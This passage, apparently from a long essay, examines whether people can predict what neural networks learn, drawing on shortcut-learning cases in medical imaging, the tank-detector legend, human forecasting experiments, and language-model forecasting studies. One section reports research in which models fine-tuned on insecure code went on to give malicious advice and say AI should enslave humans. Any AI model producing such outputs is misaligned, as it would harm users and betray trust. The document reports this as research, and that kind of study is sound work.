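Encoding is the extra error caused by early layers making the shortcut easier to use. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when the later layers train on clean data but the early layers have lost information about the core cue. Suppose the error is 40% when all layers have trained on the shortcut, 10% when none have, 25% for E(C, S) and 16% for E(S, C). The shortcut then adds 30 percentage points of error, of which encoding in the early layers accounts for 15 and forgetting for 6.

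The researchers moved the dividing line through networks of four architectures to see where each effect grew. No single block of layers accounted for all of the damage. Shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and deep layers to forgetting the core cue. The pattern varied a lot between datasets and architectures, so a watermark shortcut in one network and a background shortcut in another may sit in different layers.

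### The features that theory did predict

The first layer is the main exception. When researchers display the weights of its filters as small pictures, they usually find stripes and edges at various angles, along with some blobs of color. These filters appear in networks with different architectures, training photographs and tasks, and researchers had anticipated them from theory long before 2012.

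Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the key result in 1996, as a theory of why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They asked for a set of patterns φ_i that could rebuild small patches of natural scenes while using only a few patterns for each patch. For a patch I, with a_i as the amount of pattern i, they minimized

Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i).

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how badly the patterns rebuild the patch. The function S adds a penalty for each amount that is not zero, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A computer repeatedly found the best amounts for many patches and then adjusted the patterns. The procedure used no labels and was not designed to look for edges, but most of the patterns became short stripes at particular positions, angles and widths. Natural scenes contain many edges, and one edge pattern can represent what would otherwise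 take many separate pixels.

This counts as a forecast because the calculation used the statistics of natural scenes and no image classifier. It works for the first layer partly because that layer's input is the photograph itself, which an engineer can study before training. Neighboring pixels are also related in much the same way in photographs of ducks, submarines and kitchens, so the class labels have little influence. Finally, the filters are small. In ResNet-50, each has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and covers a tiny part of the picture, where there are few useful patterns besides edges and colors.

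Features in later layers are harder to predict than those in the first. A later layer's input is what the earlier layers learn to compute, so an engineer cannot study it before training. Later units also combine information from larger areas of the image, which allows far more possible patterns. The labels matter more too, because a combination of edges that helps to separate airliners from ships may be useless for separating breeds of dog. When Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained networks, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth, which fits this account.

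Even in the first layer, the forecast covers only the kind of filter, not how many filters there will be at each angle or which unit will contain which one. It also wouldn't help an engineer distinguish a classifier that relies on the background from one that relies on the object, because the same edge filters respond to the horizon behind a submarine and to the outline of its hull.

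## Case reports of solutions nobody expected

Many of the best-known examples of unexpected learning, including the "Clever Hans" horse classifier, come from case reports in which researchers describe how one system solved its task in a way they had not intended. Some of the most thoroughly documented cases involve medical images, where researchers can test a classifier from one hospital on patients from another.

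### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays at one hospital would also work elsewhere. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

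A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital did about as well on new X-rays from that hospital (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). The joint network was therefore hardly better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital, and its high overall score came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

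That helped because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91.5% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of the others did. A rule that looks only at the hospital, and counts ties as half right, would have an AUC of

0.915 × 0.799 + ½ (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied such a rule to the test pictures.

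They then varied the strength of this cue across sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on the ordinary test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. A classifier must use which hospital an X-ray came from to do as well as possible on the pooled X-rays, so this is a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues and does not depend on the random seed.

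To find out how a network could recognize a hospital, the researchers trained another one to do only that. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps showed that it used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because about 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided each X-ray were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

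A similar network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The researchers discovered only by looking through the pictures themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed.

Anyone who compared the two pneumonia rates could have predicted that recognizing the hospital would help a network, but predicting the exact feature would have required knowing about tokens, scanners and archive settings, and probably about differences that nobody has yet described.

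### COVID-19 and a failed expectation

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken largely from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore perfectly separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones.

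The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected this dataset to contain fewer misleading cues because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. That expectation proved wrong, as networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on new X-rays from the same source and badly on the first dataset. This is one of the few case reports in which specialists say what they had expected.

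Maps of the pixels most important to the network often highlighted the left-right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. They also tried swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's odds more than swapping the markers did, and only four raised the negative patient's odds more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold.

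The networks may have partly relied on signs of the disease, because the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. If a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam correlates with the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use it as a shortcut at both.

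Someone who knew how the teams had assembled the pictures could have predicted that the networks would learn to tell the collections apart, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would use shoulder height. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found a lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

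### Beer, beans and knees

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. They deliberately chose something that an X-ray should not show. The networks learned from more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers stress that they had found no hidden truth about beans or beer in people's knees.

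Dartmouth Health attributes such predictions to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers from particular clinics, whose patients may well have different diets. Removing these cues helped only slightly because the networks then used other patterns. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. A knee may also give some indication of a person's age, sex and weight, which could correlate with drinking beer, so some of the signal may come from the body rather than the equipment.

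The researchers expected shortcuts because they had chosen the task to produce them, but they could not list all the cues in advance and remove them. An engineer who blocks one predicted shortcut may therefore not know what the network will use instead.

### Signals that experts did not know about

Some surprising cues come from the subject of the pictures rather than from how people collected them. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye specialists had not known that such photographs contained this information.

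Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as body mass index and differences in disease, but none of these predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. The networks could still predict race after the images had been filtered so heavily that people could not recognize them as X-rays.

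In both studies the researchers trained the networks to predict sex or race, so the surprise was that the images contained this information at all. A network trained to detect a disease might not use it. But the results show that even specialists can write a badly incomplete list of the cues in an image.

Later researchers found some of the cues. In 2023, Delavari and colleagues used maps from a trained network to propose 14 differences between male and female retinas, then tested them on new photographs. Nine passed a first test, and five of those passed a second. Men's eyes, for example, had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. Eye specialists who had done no better than guessing did much better after learning these signs. In 2024, Lotter showed that the way technicians take and process chest X-rays influences the networks' predictions of race,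 which accounts for only part of the signal.

Nobody could have predicted the retinal features by asking specialists in 2018. But people could use the features once researchers had described them, so a feature can be unknown to experts and still be understandable to humans.

### A circuit that became a radio

Automatic search can also produce surprises without photographs or neural networks. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. Like the training of a classifier, such an algorithm is guided only by a score. It tries many designs, keeps those that score best and varies them to make the next generation.

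Human designers normally build oscillators with capacitors. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an evolved oscillator circuit that used none of the capacitors available to it. The tracks on the circuit board acted as a radio antenna, and the circuit amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have stopped working if somebody had switched off that computer or moved the board to an empty room.

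Engineers know that circuit tracks can pick up radio signals, but they usually regard this as interference rather than a way to build an oscillator. MIRI points out that a simulated circuit board would not have revealed the problem if its programmers had left out radio. A simulation contains only the effects its programmers consider relevant, much as a test with cue-conflict images covers only the cues somebody has thought of.

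In 1996, Adrian Thompson evolved an equally strange circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It depended on components that were not connected to the rest of the circuit, and it worked perfectly only across the 10-degree range of room temperatures in which it had evolved.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous case report in machine learning probably describes something that never happened. In one common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Then somebody noticed that all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny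 ones.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected about twenty versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's version, the tanks were in sunshine, but in Yudkowsky's the sky was cloudy. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said that the two rolls of film differed in brightness after development. In another version, the network used the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures in the morning. The versions also differ on the decade, the army and how people discovered the error.

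In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. They published a paper in 1964, and Kanal later recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. He mentioned no failure. Their method also removed overall brightness from the pictures, so it could hardly have failed in the way the story describes.

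The other part comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 about a talk he had attended some fifty years earlier. The speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked this.

Branwen proposes that Fredkin's question turned into a finding as people retold it, and that the Army's secrecy prevented a correction. This reconstruction is plausible, but nothing proves that the talk was about Kanal's system. Branwen and several others searched for an original source for more than five years without finding one, which is evidence against the story but doesn't rule out an unpublished failure elsewhere.

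Authors nevertheless repeated the story as fact. Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article with his brother Stuart, but in his own book of the same year he told it in nearly the same words without that qualification. Goodacre, Neal and Kell used it as a real example in a 1994 review for chemists, citing a BBC television program. Null and Lobur's textbook on computer organization presents it as an actual US military project.

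Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, were more careful and wrote that the story might be apocryphal, but they also asked whether their software could have helped "the Army researchers". When they covered some of the sky in a tank photograph, a standard network still recognized the tank, but its confidence dropped sharply when they covered parts of the treads. That network had not been trained on the tank photographs in the story, so the test illustrates a method but provides no evidence about the original claim.

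Retellings have begun to change a newer example in the same way. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice, but Branwen found a 2017 article that presents the flaw as a real mistake.

Authentic cases support the same point. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, on a project to recognize 54 kinds of insects. His student assistants photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier worked surprisingly well, but a map of the important pixels showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich concluded that one should always randomize the order in which data are collected, even without knowing what might otherwise go wrong.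 Randomizing would have removed the bubble cue without anyone having to predict it.

### What a case report can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a certain kind of surprise is possible. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can get a high score by recognizing which hospital an image came from, and that finding would stand however many other classifiers worked as intended. The tank story isn't proof of this kind, because the only support for it is that people have repeated it.

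Case reports cannot show how often surprises happen, because researchers seldom write a paper to report that their duck classifier used ducks. Suppose that a fraction s of all projects produce a surprising solution, and that researchers publish a surprising result with probability a and an expected one with probability b. Among published reports, the odds of a surprise are then

s / (1 − s) × a / b.

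If 5% of projects produce a surprise and researchers are 40 times as likely to publish a surprise as an expected result, about 68% of the published reports will describe surprises. The share would also be about 68% if half of all projects produced a surprise and researchers were about twice as likely to publish it. A reader who sees only the published reports cannot tell these situations apart.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because shortcuts that nobody has found go unreported. The researchers did not notice the reversed colors at Mount Sinai until they had a reason to look. Branwen argues that if biased data often made classifiers useless in practice, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need the tank story. The X-ray studies provide some examples, but most come from researchers who were looking for problems, so they do not show how common the failures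 are among classifiers in use.

A better estimate requires running the same check on every dataset in some group and reporting the negative results too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) did this on a small scale, testing whether differences in sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays in four collections. Both shortcuts were present in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither was present in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. Four collections are far too few to estimate a general rate, and the check covered only two cues, both of which the researchers had already thought of.

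## Tests of whether people can predict what a model learned

Having people commit to predictions and then scoring them directly measures how often they fail to foresee what a model learns, which published surprises do not show. This also guards against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. The existing studies mostly test whether people recognize an answer as plausible, which is easier than naming it beforehand.

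### Guessing a fooled network's labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested 1,800 people recruited online. They used images that make networks give confident wrong answers, many of which look like meaningless patterns. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 patterns that AlexNet labeled as familiar objects, such as "pinwheel" or "bagel". Each pattern appeared with AlexNet's label for it and a label drawn at random from those of the other patterns, and participants had to pick the one AlexNet had given it. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

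Across eight experiments with different kinds of images, 81% to 98% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the number of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often those people were right. When participants chose from all 48 labels, matching the network on two of 48 images was enough to beat chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. By that rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would have been counted as agreeing with the network.

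Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement. The last column below shows their figures corrected for guessing with the same formula as κ, so 0% is the agreement expected from guessing and 100% means participants always chose the network's answer.

| What participants chose between | Chance | Average agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one, for a pattern | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
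| The network's first and second choices, for a pattern | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| All 48 labels, for a pattern | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| Eight pictures of colored static, for a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 19% |
| Nine digits, for an altered handwritten digit | 11.1% | 16.0% | 6% |
| The network's label and a random one, for a photograph with a noisy patch | 50% | 73.5% | 47% |
| The network's label and a random one, for a 3D object with an altered surface | 50% | 59.6% | 19% |

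Zhou and Firestone also ran the 48-label test without mentioning a machine, and asked participants only what they would call each pattern. Average agreement was 10.0%, almost the same as when participants tried to think like a machine. Their success therefore seems to have come from what the patterns looked like to them, rather than from any knowledge of how networks work.

Scores in such tests depend heavily on how many answers are offered and how they are chosen. A person who could narrow each pattern down to ten of the 48 labels, always including the right one, but had to guess among those ten would score 10% when choosing from all 48. The same person would score about 90% when choosing between the right label and one random alternative, because the alternative would usually fall outside the ten. If the alternative always came from the same ten, the score would drop to 50%.

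Dujmović and colleagues tested this idea with ten of the patterns and four possible answers for each. When the three wrong answers were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong answers shared some visible property with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labeled one pattern "volcano", but the bright orange curve in it would also suit a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The researchers chose these alternatives by eye to make the test hard. But all of them were among the network's 1,000 classes, and it still labeled the pattern "volcano" with over 99% confidence.

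Agreement between people and the network also depended on the images. For each of ten labels, the researchers took the patterns that people had rated most and least like the labeled object. Participants beat chance on the first set and did worse than chance on the second, although the network was equally confident about both. They matched chance on static-like images that the researchers generated. On a set of patterns where ten networks largely agreed, two networks gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time.

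Zhou and Firestone had acknowledged some of these limits. They doubted that people could guess the label when an attack changes every pixel very slightly, and suggested that the limits of eyesight might be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many attacks use changes that people can see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later indicated that even subtle changes have some influence on people.

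Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could easily identify the labels without some idea of the options. Their experiments therefore show that people who see an image and a list of possible labels can sometimes recognize which one a trained network gave. An engineer trying to predict what a duck classifier will learn has neither a list of answers nor a trained network.

### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

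People can examine a trained model with explanation tools. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these tools help people detect a shortcut they do not already suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

Researchers trained some networks on pictures with a planted cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed the network's answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time. For the normal networks used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

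The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw either the classifier's answers alone or those answers with the output of one explanation tool. No rating corresponds to random guessing, so the useful comparison is between the ratings of sound and faulty classifiers. The table gives the median ratings.

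| Tool | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a tool or a warning, participants were as willing to recommend the faulty classifier as the sound one. Attribution maps and concept activation vectors lowered the faulty classifier's rating by a point, to the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident in it but did not reject it. The median rating fell below the middle in only one group, which had both a warning and concept activation vectors. These vectors can test only for properties that somebody has already thought of.

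Attribution maps can also highlight a feature that the network ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted tag. For dog pictures and the simplest kind of map, the similarity was 0.71 for a network that used the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network relied on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation tools and argues that some of them may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. However, a tool can pick up a difference between two networks without a person noticing the difference or understanding what it means.

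### Forecasts for a maze-solving network

In a setting closer to the engineer's, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, used his 2023 post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to invite readers to predict his team's findings before the team published them. The team had also recorded its own predictions throughout the project to limit hindsight bias.

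Other researchers had trained the network to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network received each maze as a small picture. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" both worked, much as wings and sky both indicate an airplane. Turner asked what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and which properties of the maze would affect its choice.

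Several forecasters expected the mouse to generally head for the top right but go to the cheese if it was close enough. They were roughly right. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated, the mouse reached the cheese 69% of the time. Otherwise, it usually ended up near the top right, though not always in the corner itself.

One forecaster also gave probabilities that various distances each separately had an influence. The table compares some of these probabilities with the team's findings, including those from a follow-up analysis by team member Peli Grietzer. The fork is the square where the two paths separate.

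| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when ... | Forecast | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the top right in a straight line | 90% | Strong evidence |
| the cheese is fewer steps from the top right | 92% | No help once the analysis included the distances found useful |
| the cheese is fewer steps from the fork | 73% | Strong evidence |
| the cheese is closer to the fork in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |

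The forecaster correctly expected the top-right corner to matter most but gave slightly more weight to the wrong measure of distance. The team itself had expected a fork closer to the top-right region to make the mouse less inclined to ignore the cheese, but their first analysis found the opposite. In a follow-up, Grietzer concluded that this effect was a statistical artifact.

Forecasts about the inside of the network varied more. Four people gave probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80% that it planned toward a single goal. Turner's team concluded that it did not. But the team also decided what counted as a single goal, and Turner favored shard theory, the view that training produces several goals that become active in different situations.

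Three forecasters gave probabilities of 85% to 92% that the researchers could edit the network's internal activity to halve its cheese-seeking without greatly disturbing its route to the top right. One simple edit lowered the median probability of choosing the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Forecasters gave lower probabilities, from 1% to 40%, that the researchers could steer the mouse to chosen places in most mazes by changing at most 0.01% of the internal values. Changing a single value often worked, but it was reliable only for places in the upper right. The researchers did not measure the success rate needed to settle the question.

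Fewer than ten people posted detailed forecasts, one of them had already heard about some results, and the open-ended questions had no chance level for comparison. Turner's questions also gave the cheese's location during training and repeatedly mentioned the top-right corner, so forecasters did not have to think of that cue themselves. One commenter suggested that people also record the assumption behind each forecast. Otherwise they can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption that led to it.

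### Forecasts about language models

People who use a language model also have to predict its behavior, usually from a few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people predict this across 79 tasks. They told participants what a model had got right or wrong and recorded how this changed the participants' beliefs about where else it would succeed.

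People generalized consistently enough for a program to predict their beliefs, but the models did not always succeed where people expected. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it, because people trust it in the wrong areas. For instance, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem might trust it with an easier question that it gets wrong.

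People have also failed to predict what a model learns from extra training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained language models further on examples of insecure computer code. The models then also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this. His team had also done "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without revealing that the team already had it, and people did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the people surveyed as experts and the result as highly unexpected to them.

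The participants did not know the outcome, so hindsight could not influence their answers. But how wrong they were depends on the size of the effect. A reader commenting on *model organisms for emergent misalignment* objects that the most striking figures come from hand-selected test questions, and that a cleaner test on another model found a much smaller effect. The reader grants that misaligned answers about 5% of the time might still be surprising. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a science that can predict such effects.

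Some of the information needed to predict what a model will learn may exist before the extra training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before this training could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules and found no strong cases where the model fitted the training data equally well but ended up better aligned. The experts may therefore have failed more because they lacked information than because the outcome depended on chance.

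### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers have also asked AI systems to forecast the results of experiments and training runs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. It was right 51.9% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. After training on the outcomes of past ideas, it was right 77% of the time on later ones. Training it on its own written explanations instead did not help, and accuracy was around 48%.

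A sensible reason can make a forecast worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the rest of a training run's error curve from its beginning. One set of 47 runs repeated the same training data several times. On these runs, Claude Opus 5's skill score fell from 0.565 to 0.007 when it also received a description of the run, including the number of passes through the data. Given the description, it mentioned memorization or overfitting in 43 of its 47 explanations and typically predicted a fall in error 2.7 times as large as the actual one. In one run, the error fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the description. The description also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction for that run, but only from 0.589 to 0.529, which was closer to the actual result.

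Those forecasts concern error, which is easier to predict than what a model learns. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts error. It used a short trial run and a description of the data to predict the final performance of more than 1,300 training runs, and it did better than several established methods.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closer to testing predictions of learned behavior. It asked language models whether training on one behavioral tendency would increase, decrease or not change another. Three models predicted effects on themselves with 60% accuracy, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but always giving the most common answer could do better, so these percentages are hard to judge. The correlation between Claude's forecasts and the measured changes was only about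 0.21 to 0.35. The effects of the same training on other models were a better guide, which again favors trial runs over reasoning in advance.

A good forecaster should also know when to be unsure. *SciPredict* (2026) tested this with 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The AI models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their confidence. The experiments were not training runs, but the results are a reason to ask forecasters for probabilities as well as answers.

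### A fair test with three classes

None of these studies asked people to name, before training, the cue that an image classifier would use. The airplane, duck and submarine example could provide such a test:

1. Before anyone trains the network, forecasters examine the 300 training photographs, the design of the network and the training method. They write down the cues they expect it to use, without seeing a list.
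2. The organizers then show them a list: background, outline, surface texture and "none of these". Each forecaster divides 100% among the four.
3. Someone who has not seen the forecasts makes 600 cue-conflict images. Each has the outline of one class, the surface texture of another and the background of the third. There are six ways to arrange the classes, with 100 images of each.
4. Engineers train the network and show it the images. If its answers follow one cue on more than half of them, that cue is the outcome. Otherwise the outcome is "none of these".

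Step 1 tests whether people can name a cue, and step 2 tests whether they can recognize one. None of the images has a watermark, so a classifier that relied on a watermark would match each listed cue on about a third of the images, as would a classifier that always answered "airplane". Both would correctly count as "none of these", but a classifier that followed each of the three listed cues equally often would wrongly count as "none of these" too.

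Such images look unlike ordinary photographs, and Wolnitza and Dellen found that unfamiliarity alone can lower a network's score. The organizers should therefore also make some images the same way but with all three cues pointing to one class. If the classifier gets those images wrong, its answers to the other images mean little.

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. If p_k is the probability given to outcome k, and o_k is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, the score is

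B = Σ (p_k − o_k)².

Lower scores are better. Complete confidence in the right outcome scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong one scores 2. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to background, 20% to outline, 20% to texture and 10% to "none of these". If the classifier follows the background, the score is

(0.5 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34.

If it follows texture, the score is 0.5² + 0.2² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.94. Someone who had no idea and gave each outcome 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. The forecaster therefore does better than that person in the first case and worse in the second.

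Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score on average (lower is better). If the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.66. Claiming 80% for background, and reducing the other probabilities in proportion, raises it to 0.78.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of a forecaster's score comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Suppose eight of ten runs follow the background and two follow texture. The forecaster's average score is 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.46. Someone who knew these proportions, and gave 80% to background and 20% to texture, would average 0.32. So 0.32 of the forecaster's score comes from chance, and the remaining 0.14 from what the forecaster did not know.

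One set of photographs would still provide little evidence of how well people can forecast. A forecaster with accurate probabilities would score only 0.09 better on average than someone with no idea, while individual scores would typically vary by about 0.32 between tasks. If every task were about as uncertain as this one, the average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 50 different classification tasks.

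## Groups of people that found surprising solutions

A group of people can also reach a solution that no member planned and no outsider foresaw. If such groups resemble networks closely enough, some of the difficulty of predicting what a duck classifier will learn is not specific to neural networks, and experiments on people could help explain it. Li, Gai and Zhang came close to this comparison when they modeled training photographs as a population of players whose successful strategies spread. Their model contains no people, so testing the comparison requires studies of human groups.

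### The same songs, different hits

We can rarely tell how much of a group's success was due to chance, because we normally see events play out only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running the same small market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download each song. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned those who saw download counts to eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero.

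The choices of people who saw no counts gave the researchers a measure of each song's quality. To measure unpredictability, they took song i's share of all downloads in world j, m_ij, and compared the worlds in pairs:

u_i = average of |m_ij − m_ik| over all pairs of worlds j and k.

For example, if a song got 2%, 2%, 3% and 9% of the downloads in four worlds, the six differences between pairs of worlds would average 3.7 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all songs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two random groups and measured the difference between the groups.

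A song's share of the downloads varied more between the worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. One experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. Another listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the download counts more influential. In that experiment, the worlds differed even more, and the successful songs took a larger share of the downloads.

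The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of middling songs were the hardest to predict. A later experiment found similar results with 2,930 participants whose backgrounds and tastes differed considerably from those of the original group.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove the unpredictability of a song's success. They add that success looks predictable afterwards because people who can see one another's choices seem to agree about what is good. However, a hit song does not solve a problem as a classifier does, so the experiment is evidence about chance, not about surprising solutions.

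### When a small lead lasts

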